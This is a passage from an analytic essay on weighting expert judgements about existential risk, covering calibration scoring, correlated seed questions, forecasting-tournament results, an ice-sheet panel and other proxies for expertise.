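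Cooke and colleagues also compared how close each method's best guesses came to the truth, which the classical model's scores don't directly measure. A simple average of the experts' medians missed by about 1.58 times as much as the median of the performance-weighted pool. Part of that difference came from averaging medians instead of whole distributions. The median of the equal-weight pool did better than the simple average of medians by a factor of 1.29, so the weights themselves account for a factor of only about 1.2. Even that probably overstates their benefit, because Cooke and colleagues describe no held-back seeds for this comparison.

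Results on new questions are mixed. Colson and Cooke report that the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value than the equal-weighted median in 74% of the 75 million predictions in Eggstaff's project, but those predictions reused the seed questions of only 62 panels in different combinations. Cooke mentions an older comparison that found no significant difference.

### Objections to the scores

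Clemen also asked whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly for each quantity, and they may not. An expert who knew the answers to all ten seeds could honestly give narrow intervals that contain every answer, but would then earn a calibration score of at most 0.55. The same expert could score 0.83 by setting one interval above the true answer and another below it. Cooke replies that rewarding individual answers is a different goal from producing an accurate, informative combination. This defends the purpose of the score but does not remove the incentive. Few experts know enough about their own errors to exploit it, though one who looked up some of the answers might.

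The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had already questioned calibration as a measure of merit in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). He argued that every coherent forecaster who receives feedback is almost certain of being calibrated in the long run, so calibration gives no reason to prefer one over another. In the short run, a calibration score gives forecasters an incentive to hedge. A doctor who knows that 10% of all patients have a disease can be perfectly calibrated by giving every patient a 10% chance of having it, regardless of symptoms. The classical model's information score protects only weakly against such vague forecasts.

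A better defence is that the seeds mainly expose gross overconfidence, which is a fault on any view of merit. Cooke calculates how well they do this. With ten seeds, an expert whose 90% intervals contain only 60% of the true values has a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05, so a threshold of 0.05 would pass nearly half of such severely overconfident experts. The same expert has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one with ten seeds, and a 24% chance with five. If the intervals contain 80% of the true values, even 50 seeds cannot reliably distinguish the expert from a perfectly calibrated one.

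Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, rejected unequal weights altogether. They thought significant benefits unlikely because it is so hard to construct a reliable and valid measure of substantive expertise (knowledge of the subject itself). Cooke (2015), in a response with the same title, objected that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe argued in the subtitle of their reply, *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), that only experimental evidence can determine whether unequal weights are useful.

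The shuffling test suggests that scores capture a skill that persists from one seed question to the next, which is hard to reconcile with the view that expertise cannot be measured at all. But the skill is in stating uncertainty about a particular set of quantities. A specialist who understands a danger better than anyone else may still give intervals that are too narrow, and so score worse than a cautious generalist who knows much less.

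*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018) used data from the geopolitical forecasting project described earlier. Participants gave probabilities for events that would either happen or not within about a year, which makes this the evidence closest in form to a question about extinction. In every year in which the researchers formed a group from the previous year's best forecasters, that group was more accurate than the others. In 2013–14, the one year with enough data, they also applied Cooke's weights within the top group, and accuracy improved slightly. Neither this improvement nor the top group's advantage that year was statistically significant, and the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. A benefit from weighting was perhaps harder to find in the top group because its members had already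 been selected for accuracy.

A test on panels of language models fits this explanation. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, used a simpler weighting rule inspired by Cooke's. The rule brought little benefit in a panel of three similar models. In a mixed panel of seven, it raised accuracy on a hard set of exam questions from 83.8% with equal weights to 87.8%, about the same as the best model alone.

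### When one surprise moves all the answers

Seidenfeld also warned that calibration surveys are useless unless the analyst considers how the questions are connected. According to Calleo, the debate over the classical model overlooked this problem until 2026. In a study of political violence that Calleo examines, eight of the 21 seeds are regional counts of terrorist attacks in 2016, so an expert who missed a single worldwide surge could be scored as making eight separate errors.

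In the most extreme of the simulations mentioned earlier, with 100 strongly correlated seeds, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 instead of the expected 5%. Real panels have far fewer seeds, so the error is smaller. With the same strong correlation, the share of these experts scoring below 0.05 was 14% for ten seeds and 25% for twenty.

Calleo measures the problem of correlated seeds with a "design effect". When there are many independent seeds, a well-calibrated expert's test statistic averages about 3. If correlation raises the average to 6, the design effect is 2, and the effective number of seeds is half the actual number. In the most extreme simulation the design effect was 7.86, so 100 seeds provided only as much information as about 13 independent ones.

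Adding more questions of the same kind cannot raise the effective number indefinitely. Suppose every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least ρ, measured by where the true values fall in the expert's distributions. For the usual three quantiles, Calleo proves that the effective number is always below 3.684/ρ. If ρ is 0.25, even a very long list of seeds provides no more evidence than about 15 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is about 7. To get stronger evidence, an analyst therefore needs seeds whose true values depend on different causes.

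Correlation also harms some experts more than others. A surprise common to many seeds fully affects an expert who knows little about them, even if that expert gives suitably wide intervals, whereas a better-informed expert will have foreseen part of it. In a simulated panel with 20 seeds, more than a quarter of the calibrated but uninformed experts scored below 0.05 under the strongest correlation. Correcting for the correlation reduced this to about 9%.

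To estimate the correlation in real panels, Calleo assumes that two seeds are more closely connected the more of three attributes they share: type of quantity, region and period. The table gives the results for three panels, with the range under alternative assumptions in brackets. The scores are those of the expert on whom each panel's conclusions most depend.

| Panel | Seeds | Effective seeds | Original score | Corrected score |
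|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 (8–15) | Below 0.001 | 0.047 (0.011–0.100) |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 (10–15) | 0.015 | 0.079 (0.017–0.145) |
| Oil and growth | 20 | 11 (8–14) | 0.011 | 0.107 (0.057–0.212) |

Only the oil expert stays above 0.05 under every assumption. Whether the other two do depends on how the analyst describes the seeds and how far the analyst assumes the correlation extends, and the data do not settle either choice. Most of the other experts in these panels still fail after the correction, so correlation alone does not explain their poor scores.

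The correction matters more when experts must pass a fixed threshold. Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies, a set that only partly overlaps with the 45 panels up to 2006. Without a correction, 75% of the experts scored below 0.05. With an assumed design effect of 2, which is close to the estimates for political violence and oil, 53% did. In a panel of eight, a threshold of 0.05 would therefore keep about four experts with the correction and two without it. The optimised weights changed less, because the correction often leaves the ranking of experts unchanged. With the same design effect, the expert with the most weight changed in only 9% of the studies.

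Correlation between seed questions also makes bad experts harder to detect. In one simulation with 30 seed questions, an expert's 90% intervals had only 65% of the correct width. An analyst would have detected this 65% of the time if the questions were independent, but only 34% of the time if they were correlated, even knowing the exact correlation. A score that isn't corrected for the correlation flags more bad experts, but only because it also flags more good ones.

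### Weights without a cut-off

Calleo also tested whole pools on simulated panels of eight experts, using 20 seed questions to set the weights and 40 new questions to test them. The pools were scored with a proper scoring rule for quantiles, which is less generous to narrow distributions than the combined score. With the optimised cut-off, the pool again relied on one or two experts and did little or no better than equal weights. When every expert was weighted in proportion to their combined score, the pool's average error was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights.

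Correcting the scores for correlation did not improve these pools and sometimes made them slightly worse. Calleo explains that the uncorrected scores rate every expert too low, but still shift weight toward the better experts when the bad ones are clearly worse. A score can therefore misrepresent an expert's competence and still work well as a weight.

These simulations made some experts better than others by design, so there were differences in skill for performance weights to reflect. Colson and Cooke cross-validated only optimised weights, which did beat equal weights on new questions by their measure. It therefore remains uncertain whether real panels would also do better without the cut-off. But the simulations are a reason to doubt that the cut-off's success on the original seed questions will carry over to new ones.

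This weakens the case for trimming a prior set by calibration, because under the maxmin rule weights matter only when they exclude an expert. Exclusion has weaker support than gradual weighting and is more sensitive to the treatment of correlated seeds. Suppose the expert from the terrorism panel were the member of the eight-estimate panel who said 50%, and all the others had passed a threshold of 0.05. The original score of 0.015 would exclude this expert and reduce the upper probability to 20%. The corrected score of 0.079 would keep the expert in the set, and the upper probability would remain 50%. If the analyst instead assumed that only seeds of the same type were correlated, the score would be 0.017, and the upper probability would again be 20%.

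## Seed questions for catastrophes that have never happened

Most panels in the Delft database could test their experts on questions similar to those the panel needed to answer. For example, a property manager estimating next year's rents can answer seed questions about this year's. An existential catastrophe has no earlier instances to ask about, so an analyst who wants to score experts has to find a substitute for those instances.

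### What a seed has to do

A usable seed question can be answered soon, comes from the expert's own field, and takes the same skill to answer well as the target question. Hanea and Nane rank predictions about the target's own subject as the best seeds. They consider questions about past data on that subject, or predictions about a neighbouring subject, reasonable, and they call past data on a neighbouring subject the "last resort".

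Hanea and Nane give the example of estimating a parasite's effect on a species of oyster when nobody had data on that combination. For seed questions, the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. Someone studying engineered pandemics could try something similar with natural epidemics, which have the right kind of outcome but a different cause, or laboratory accidents, which are closer in cause but have mostly harmed few people. Both are much looser analogies than those in the oyster example. The best-documented cases also can't serve as seed questions, because specialists already know them. Hanea and Nane admit that nobody has yet established how well experts extrapolate to related subjects.

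The condition about the expert's own field is based on a 1988 experiment by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs, which found that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions (almanac questions) did not predict their performance on questions from their field. According to the online encyclopaedia Knowledge (XXG), experienced and inexperienced experts did about equally well outside their field, but the experienced ones did much better inside it. An analyst using almanac questions would therefore have given both groups about the same weight.

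Methods for combining judgements seem to carry over to new kinds of question better than rankings of individuals do. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, tested the Delphi method, in which participants revise their answers after seeing feedback from the group. They gave short-range prediction questions to eight groups of about 20 students and graduates, and obtained satisfactory answers to 32 of the 40 questions. The method worked at least as well as it had on almanac questions. If that holds generally, an analyst facing an unfamiliar kind of question has more reason to trust the group's pooled judgement than a ranking of its members.

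For existential risk, the three conditions conflict, because questions that resolve within a year or two are rarely about anything like extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

### The tournament's short-run record

The XPT provides the most direct test of whether short-run questions can serve as seed questions for existential risk, because the same people answered both kinds of question. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically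 significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Superforecasters and domain experts tied overall, but they were better on different subjects. The experts gave higher probabilities to the AI progress that happened, while the superforecasters were less over-optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Since the choice of seed questions can determine which group scores higher, an analyst who wants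 weights for AI risk should not take them from questions about hydrogen.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which then did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. This is a problem for using such questions as seeds. If an analyst added the no-change algorithm to the panel because of its score, it would do at least as well on the seeds as most of the human members, but its estimate for human extinction would be worthless because it would always be zero.

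A human forecaster can have a milder form of the same habit. Someone who expects most things to stay as they are will score well in calm years and will probably also give low estimates of catastrophic risk. Their good score is then evidence that the years were calm, but it is weak evidence that they would notice something new approaching.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend. This benefit of averaging is lost with a set of priors, because the maxmin rule usually depends on a single estimate.

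### Two ways to read a correlation of zero

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore give a decision-maker no reason to discount either the high estimates or the low ones.

Perhaps short-run accuracy is irrelevant to the long-run question. Skill at judging how fast the price of hydrogen will fall may have little to do with skill at judging whether a pathogen could kill everyone. The success of the simple algorithms fits this explanation, because good scores in the tournament came largely from recognising that trends persist.

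Alternatively, the test may have been too weak to detect a real relationship. With all 169 participants, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level. Many participants dropped out, which raises that threshold. Luck in the scores also weakens the observed correlation. Suppose that half the variation in scores on 38 questions is luck, and that the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.2. The expected observed correlation is then only 0.14. The questions also overlap in subject, so they provide less information than 38 unrelated ones would.

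The tournament's scores separated its participants from the general public, so they can detect large differences in skill. Differences among the participants were harder to detect because the organisers had already selected people for accuracy or specialist knowledge. A correlation of zero within such a group doesn't mean that the correlation would be zero in an unselected group.

Another reason for caution about the result is that the correlation measures whether accurate forecasters give higher or lower estimates than others, not whether their estimates are better. If accuracy does carry over to long-run questions, and the true probability of a catastrophe lies near the middle of the participants' estimates, the accurate forecasters would cluster there and the others would scatter on both sides. The correlation would still be zero. A better test would be whether the most accurate quarter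 of participants disagree with one another less than the rest do.

The institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible. That is fair, and because the null result has two plausible explanations, it gives a decision-maker no grounds for using a cut-off to exclude anyone.

### How little a non-event reveals

An analyst would need many questions about unlikely disasters to tell experts apart, because each disaster that doesn't happen provides little evidence. Suppose one expert gives each of a series of independent disasters a probability of 0.1% and another gives each of them 1%. When a disaster doesn't happen, the first expert had given that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the first expert by a ratio of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.

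Ratios from independent questions multiply. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower forecast, the analyst needs n non-events, where

n = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

If one disaster happens, the ratio is 0.01/0.001, or 10 to 1 in favour of the higher forecast, which cancels about 254 non-events. Even if the lower forecast is exactly right, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the 331 disasters happens, and the analyst would then have to start almost from the beginning.

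If all 38 of the XPT's resolved questions had been of this kind and none of the disasters had occurred, the odds in favour of the 0.1% forecaster would be only 1.4 to 1. The Brier score would not help, because the two experts' scores would differ by about 0.0001 per non-event, and a single disaster would cancel the 0.1% forecaster's advantage from about 180 non-events.

The same calculation for other pairs of estimates from the eight-estimate panel gives very different results:

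| Forecasts compared | Non-events needed to favour the lower one by 20 to 1 | Odds for the higher one after a single event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% and 0.1% | About 3,330 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 1% | About 330 | 10 to 1 |
| 1% and 6% | 58 | 6 to 1 |
| 6% and 20% | 19 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 6% and 50% | 5 | 8.3 to 1 |

High forecasts of rare events are much easier to discredit than low ones. If five separate disasters all fail to happen, an expert who gave each of them 50% already scores worse than one who gave each 6%. But an expert who says 0.01% when the true probability is 0.1% can go a lifetime without seeing any of the events happen. Trimming experts by their scores on such seeds would therefore tend to remove alarmists from the set of priors and leave complacent experts in it, which lowers the upper probability. The bias is limited because an expert who gives 50% to a catastrophe this century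 need not give a high probability to anything in the next two years, though in that case the seeds don't test the expert's estimate for the century.

Goodwin and Wright argue in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that nobody can collect much data on rare events, so it is hard to measure how well anyone assigns probabilities to them. They give the example of the British national lottery, where a given set of numbers had one chance in 13,983,816 of winning. Anybody can state that probability confidently without a track record, because the lottery's mechanism is known. The probability of extinction is hard to judge because extinction is both rare and disputed in its mechanism.

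A broader class of events supplies more data. Goodwin and Wright note that the number of terrorist attacks in the world in a year is easier to predict than the number of terrorist kidnappings in a week. An analyst could likewise ask about all epidemics instead of only those that might end civilisation, but more common events are less like the target. Goodwin and Wright also warn that a record of the past is a biased sample, since the rarest and most harmful events are unlikely to be in it. Extinction cannot be in it at all, because nobody would be left to record it.

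### The nearest working case

The best example of performance weighting applied to an unprecedented change is *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), which estimates how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will raise sea level. The study used the judgments of 22 specialists, gathered at two workshops in early 2018, in Washington and near London. The experts gave quantiles for three processes in each of three ice sheets: snow accumulation, meltwater run-off and the discharge of ice into the sea. Their estimates covered warming of 2°C and of 5°C by 2100, and dates as late as 2300.

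The experts also answered 16 seed questions from glaciology. In an earlier study, Bamber and a colleague had used a similar question about the average gain or loss of ice per square metre on Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009–10. Few specialists would remember the figure, but all should be able to give a sensible range.

The analysts set aside two experts who had misunderstood definitions and scored the other 20. The *Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise* lists their calibration scores, which run from about 0.00000001 to 0.52. Only eight experts scored above the chosen threshold of 0.01. A threshold of 0.05 would have kept six, and the optimised cut-off would have kept two. Those two received 58% of the weight even in the pool of eight. Bamber and colleagues say they picked 0.01 partly to keep experts from both workshops well represented, so they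 did not select experts on competence alone.

Bamber and colleagues got a fairly stable pool with a fixed threshold of 0.01, whereas Cooke and colleagues found that optimised weights for the same panel were erratic. When Bamber and colleagues removed one seed at a time, the pool's calibration score stayed between 0.29 and 0.66, compared with 0.63 with all the seeds.

The table gives each pool's estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 with 5°C of warming. The figures exclude about 8 cm that would result if the ice kept melting at its 2000–2010 rate. In the first two pools, the processes can be linked, so heavy run-off may coincide with heavy discharge. In the last two, the processes are assumed to be independent, which usually narrows the range of the estimate.

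| Pool | Processes | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts, equal weights | Linked | 46 cm | 179 cm |
| Eight experts, performance weights | Linked | 43 cm | 170 cm |
| All 20 experts, equal weights | Independent | 81 cm | 177 cm |
| Two experts, optimised cut-off | Independent | 51 cm | 130 cm |

Among the eight experts who passed the threshold, replacing equal weights with performance weights lowered the 95th percentile by only 5%. Excluding experts changed the results much more. Going from all 20 experts to the best two lowered the median by over a third and the 95th percentile by more than a quarter. The pattern was the same for an earlier panel of nine experts, who considered 3°C of warming. Equal weights gave a 95th percentile of 112 cm, and the optimised cut-off, which again left two experts, gave 72 cm.

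The experts who failed the test gave higher estimates on average. The equal-weight pool had a mean of 86 cm for all 20 experts and 63 cm for the eight who passed, so the other 12 must have averaged about a metre. People who are bad at stating uncertainty may also exaggerate the danger, or the threshold may have removed a view that will turn out to be right. Nobody can check before 2100, and the seed questions can't settle it because they only tested what the experts knew about ice in the present and recent past.

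Scoring didn't settle the disagreement among the better experts. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reanalysed the panel and found that the two top scorers expected average contributions of 79 cm and 43 cm. The eight experts' 95th percentiles ranged from just under one metre to 2.1 metres, while the pool's was 1.65 metres. The expert who gave 2.1 metres had only 9% of the weight, but a planner who kept all eight as a set and wanted a sea wall that satisfied each one's 95th percentile would still have to build for 2.1 metres.

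### What ice sheets have that extinction lacks

The ice-sheet panel could use the classical model because the panel's targets were larger versions of processes that happen every year. Snow accumulates, meltwater runs off and ice breaks away, and satellites have measured the results for about 25 years. An expert who understands this year's discharge knows something about discharge in 2100. The seeds and targets also had the same format, three quantiles for a physical quantity, whereas an extinction forecast is a single probability.

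Even so, the seeds were an imperfect match for the targets. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that it is hard to calibrate experts against known data when they are assessing "never-before-observed phenomena driven by poorly understood processes". The most worrying projections for Antarctica depend on such a process, the collapse of tall ice cliffs at the edge of the sea. The Antarctic estimates from Bamber and colleagues' panel lay between those of a model that included this process and those of the same model without it. The upper tail depends heavily on cliff collapse, but an expert's score on the seeds gives little indication of whether that expert is right about it.

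Kurowicka and colleagues reject the conclusion that some problems are too uncertain for this treatment. They argue that risk analysts have always dealt with insufficient data and untested models, and that "deep uncertainty" has become an excuse for returning to unstructured discussion. They are right about structure, since precise definitions, private answers and recorded reasoning are useful whether or not the analyst can score anyone. But their argument doesn't provide seed questions where none exist. The nuclear safety panels they have in mind could break an accident down into physical steps, such as how a radioactive plume disperses and settles, and test experts on measurements of those steps.

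An analyst could break down existential risks in the same way. For a pandemic, there may be decent seeds on how fast infections spread and how long vaccines take to arrive. But much of the disagreement concerns the final step, from catastrophe to extinction. As a crude estimate, dividing the XPT's medians for extinction by those for catastrophe suggests that the experts thought about 30% of catastrophes would lead to extinction (6% against 20%) and the superforecasters about 11% (1% against 9%). The two groups therefore differed by a factor of 2.2 on the first step, the probability of a catastrophe, and 2.7 on the second. On this estimate, better seeds for the first step would still leave more than half of the sixfold gap. Nobody can observe how often a catastrophe on that scale leads to extinction, because none has happened in modern times.

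The risks also differ in this respect. Epidemics come in all sizes, so pandemics are the most like ice sheets of the main risks. There have been nuclear crises and false alarms, but only one war in which anyone used nuclear weapons. For a loss of control over AI, there are measurements of what the systems can do and a growing record of small incidents, but it is disputed whether these are smaller versions of the catastrophe. A cut-off based on seeds might therefore become defensible for some risks long before others.

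### What the questions resolving in 2030 could add

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the participants made their forecasts. The subjects include global temperature, the cost of hydrogen, spending on computer research and the share of people in work in rich countries. With more questions, luck will affect the scores less. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to examine whether the people who were accurate over the first few years were also accurate over eight, and whether the best medium-term forecasters hold different views on long-term risk.

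This comparison could help separate the two readings of the zero correlation. If accuracy over three years does not predict accuracy over eight, even on similar questions, it is unlikely to predict accuracy about 2100. If it does predict it well, skill lasts longer than sceptics suppose, and the weakness of the earlier test becomes the more plausible explanation for the zero correlation. Even then, applying the result to existential risk would require extrapolating from eight years to nearly eighty, and from quantities with trends to an event without one.

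Some single questions could also help show which group forecasts better, though mostly if they resolve one particular way. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. Questions on which the groups agreed won't help. For example, both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030.

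All of these results will also measure the participants as they were in October 2022. A forecaster who was badly wrong about AI then may have learned from it, so an analyst in 2030 who uses the old scores to exclude that person's current estimate could be excluding it for a mistake the person no longer makes. Repeating the questions with the same people every year or two would reduce this problem but require shorter horizons.

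The most relevant observation, that no existential catastrophe has happened, will carry very little weight. Suppose one member of the eight-estimate panel gives a catastrophe a 1% chance over a hundred years and another gives it 50%, and both spread the risk evenly over the period. Eight years without a catastrophe favour the first expert by a factor of only about 1.06. Reaching a factor of 20 would take around 440 years.

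## Judging expertise without a track record

An analyst who cannot score experts on catastrophes can look for other signs of competence, most obviously experience. But experience produces skill only in some kinds of work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for developing skill, although Klein had spent his career studying the successes of people such as fire commanders and Kahneman had spent his documenting errors of judgement. The environment must contain valid cues, which are signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and people must have enough practice and feedback to learn them.

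Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test does, because the infants show early symptoms and the nurses have seen many cases. Stock traders get plenty of practice but have little to learn from it, because prices already reflect any public information that would predict them. Kahneman and Klein give long-term political forecasting as an example of an environment with too few valid cues. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

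Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about how competent experts are because they had studied different professions. Psychologists who were impressed by expertise had mostly studied fields such as physics, and those who were unimpressed, fields such as clinical psychology. The review found skill among astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists; auditors, for instance, may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly.

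Estimating the probability of extinction meets neither condition. Nobody has practised it, and Shanteau lists the most similar professions among those whose experts perform poorly. Specialists may still be skilled at parts of the problem, as virologists are at judging how fast infections spread.

The feedback that people do get may mislead them. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician who felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands and often correctly predicted which of them would develop typhoid, because the examination infected them. In existential risk, someone who has warned of nuclear war for thirty years can believe that the warnings helped to prevent it, while someone who dismissed the danger can feel vindicated because no war occurred. Confidence doesn't reveal who is right either, because it depends largely on how consistent a person's information is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence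 can make someone very confident.

These conditions apply to intuitive judgements, which come to mind through recognition. An expert who reasons explicitly needs less practice, but an argument about extinction usually includes at least one number that the expert has to estimate by judgement.

### Credentials and test scores

Most surveys of experts select people by their careers. Participants in the 2026 study of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues needed two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research or policy. They chose which of the 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose specialists rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, reasoning that generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. They add that volunteers for such a survey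 may be unusually worried about AI, and that experts may be especially worried about their own subject.

Meeting entry rules like these shows that someone knows a field, but it is weak evidence that they can estimate the probability of its dangers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a test of 76 people on questions about natural resource management. Participants with the title of professor or doctor did not clearly outperform the others, and age, employer and previous experience of giving expert advice on the Great Barrier Reef made no clear difference. The 54 participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who had not, which gives slight support to a rule based on publications. But the study compared so many characteristics that one such difference could easily be due to chance.

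Tests of ability predict forecasting skill a little better. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) gave volunteers about 50 minutes of tests, then tracked the forecasts of the 326 most active on 188 geopolitical questions. Forecasting skill correlated 0.13 to 0.17 with education, about 0.1 with knowledge of current affairs and 0.20 to 0.22 with intelligence. With a correlation of 0.21, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen forecasters would be the more accurate one about 57% of the time.

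These small differences added up across a crowd. On 64 later questions, the unweighted average of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.271, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Weighting people by their test results, education and other personal characteristics improved the score to 0.239. Weighting them by their accuracy on 60 earlier questions gave scores between 0.238 and 0.251, depending on how the researchers measured accuracy.

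This is the best result for any substitute for a track record discussed here, but it still depends on track records, because Himmelstein and colleagues used another 64 resolved questions to estimate how much weight each characteristic should get. For existential risk, an analyst would have to use those weights from geopolitics. Specialists on a panel probably also differ less in education and intelligence than a crowd of volunteers, so the tests would be less useful for telling them apart. Once 20 questions had resolved, people's past performance predicted their accuracy better than their personal characteristics did.

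### What colleagues think

Experts in a small field know each other's work, so an analyst might ask them whom to trust. *Expert Status and Performance* reports on workshops whose participants predicted how well they and their colleagues would answer a set of questions. In three of the workshops, the ratings people received from colleagues correlated with their years of experience at about 0.5 and with their self-ratings at between 0.68 and 0.85. An analyst who combines peer ratings with credentials may therefore be counting much of the same evidence twice.

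*Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) reviews research on how well groups recognise their best members. Perceived expertise correlates only modestly with actual expertise, and reputation, age and gender can all distort the ratings. Groups do better when a member who finds the answer can demonstrate it to the others, as in the code-breaking game Mastermind. In such cases, they tend to give their better members more influence, even without ranking them explicitly, and perform about as well as the best individual. Estimating the probability of extinction is not such a case, because nobody can demonstrate to the others that an estimate is correct.

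Citations are also a form of peer rating, collected over years, but they measure attention. A startling estimate can attract many citations from people who think it is wrong.

The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner turned mutual ratings into a method for reaching consensus. Each expert divides a total weight of 1 among the panel members, including themselves, and replaces their own estimate with the resulting weighted average. They repeat this until everyone has the same estimate. Suppose Ada and Ben each give themselves 0.5, each other 0.4 and Cleo 0.1, while Cleo keeps 0.6 and gives the other two 0.2 each. If Ada and Ben start at 20% and Cleo at 1%, they converge on 16.2%, with Cleo's starting estimate carrying a fifth of the weight. Cleo has lost influence because the other two rate each other highly, and the calculation takes no account of who is accurate. Martini and Sprenger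 describe an argument, which Sprenger helped to develop, that the method is better seen as a model of social influence than as a way of finding the truth. On an existential-risk panel, two members of the same school of thought could easily gain influence in the way Ada and Ben do.

### Coherence and consistency

Some tests use only the expert's own answers. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. For example, extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI. To weight experts by coherence, an analyst asks each of them about several related events, finds the nearest coherent set of probabilities, and gives less weight to experts whose answers are further from it. Himmelstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which skilled forecasters tended to be highly coherent. An incoherent set of answers must include at least one wrong probability,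 but every estimate on the eight-estimate panel, from 0.01% to 50%, could belong to a coherent set of beliefs.

The measure of distance can also favour optimists. Suppose two experts consider two mutually exclusive causes of extinction. One gives a probability of 0.01% to each cause and 0.01% to extinction from either one, while the other gives 10% to all three. Both make the same mistake, because the combined probability should be twice as large. But the gap is 0.01 percentage points for the optimist and 10 for the pessimist, so a penalty based on ordinary distance would be a thousand times larger for the pessimist. Measuring the gap as a ratio would penalise both equally.

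Another test, the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, needs no correct answers. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009) explains that a good judge responds differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. The index is the ratio of an expert's discrimination between different cases to their inconsistency on similar ones.

Suppose an expert estimates the risk in three pandemic scenarios twice, a month apart. The answers are 1% and 1.2% for the mildest scenario, 3% and 2.8% for the next, and 5% and 5.2% for the worst. The variance between the three averages is about 200 times the variance within the pairs, which is excellent. An expert whose answers were all ten times as high would have the same ratio, and so would one who swapped the figures for the mildest and worst scenarios. The index is therefore unaffected by how high the probabilities are, which is the main thing existential-risk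 experts disagree about.

The index has worked in tasks with clear right answers. Weiss and Shanteau (2007) found that it measured arithmetic skill reasonably well compared with measures that used the correct answers, and they report similar results for golf putting. People who practise these tasks see their mistakes, so those who become consistent usually become accurate too. The results were less encouraging in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, in which Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. Scores on the index were unrelated to flight experience and did not differ significantly between the three groups. Flying may not teach people to judge these risks, or the index may fail to measure what pilots learn.

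Inconsistency is still a good reason to trust someone less. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to diagnose 861 patients. The researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians because the models applied the same rule every time. But consistency is hard to measure for a single momentous event. Lee (2012) points out that consistency tests take time because they have to repeat the same or very similar questions, and an expert who has published an extinction estimate is unlikely to forget it between rounds.

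### Reasons and effort

A careful expert might write more, give more reasons or change their mind after a good discussion. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such signs could replace seed questions. It compared 21 ways of combining probabilities, using two sets of geopolitical forecasts and a workshop on 25 published findings in social and behavioural science. Workshop participants estimated the chance that each finding had held up in a repeat study by other researchers, whose results were already known.

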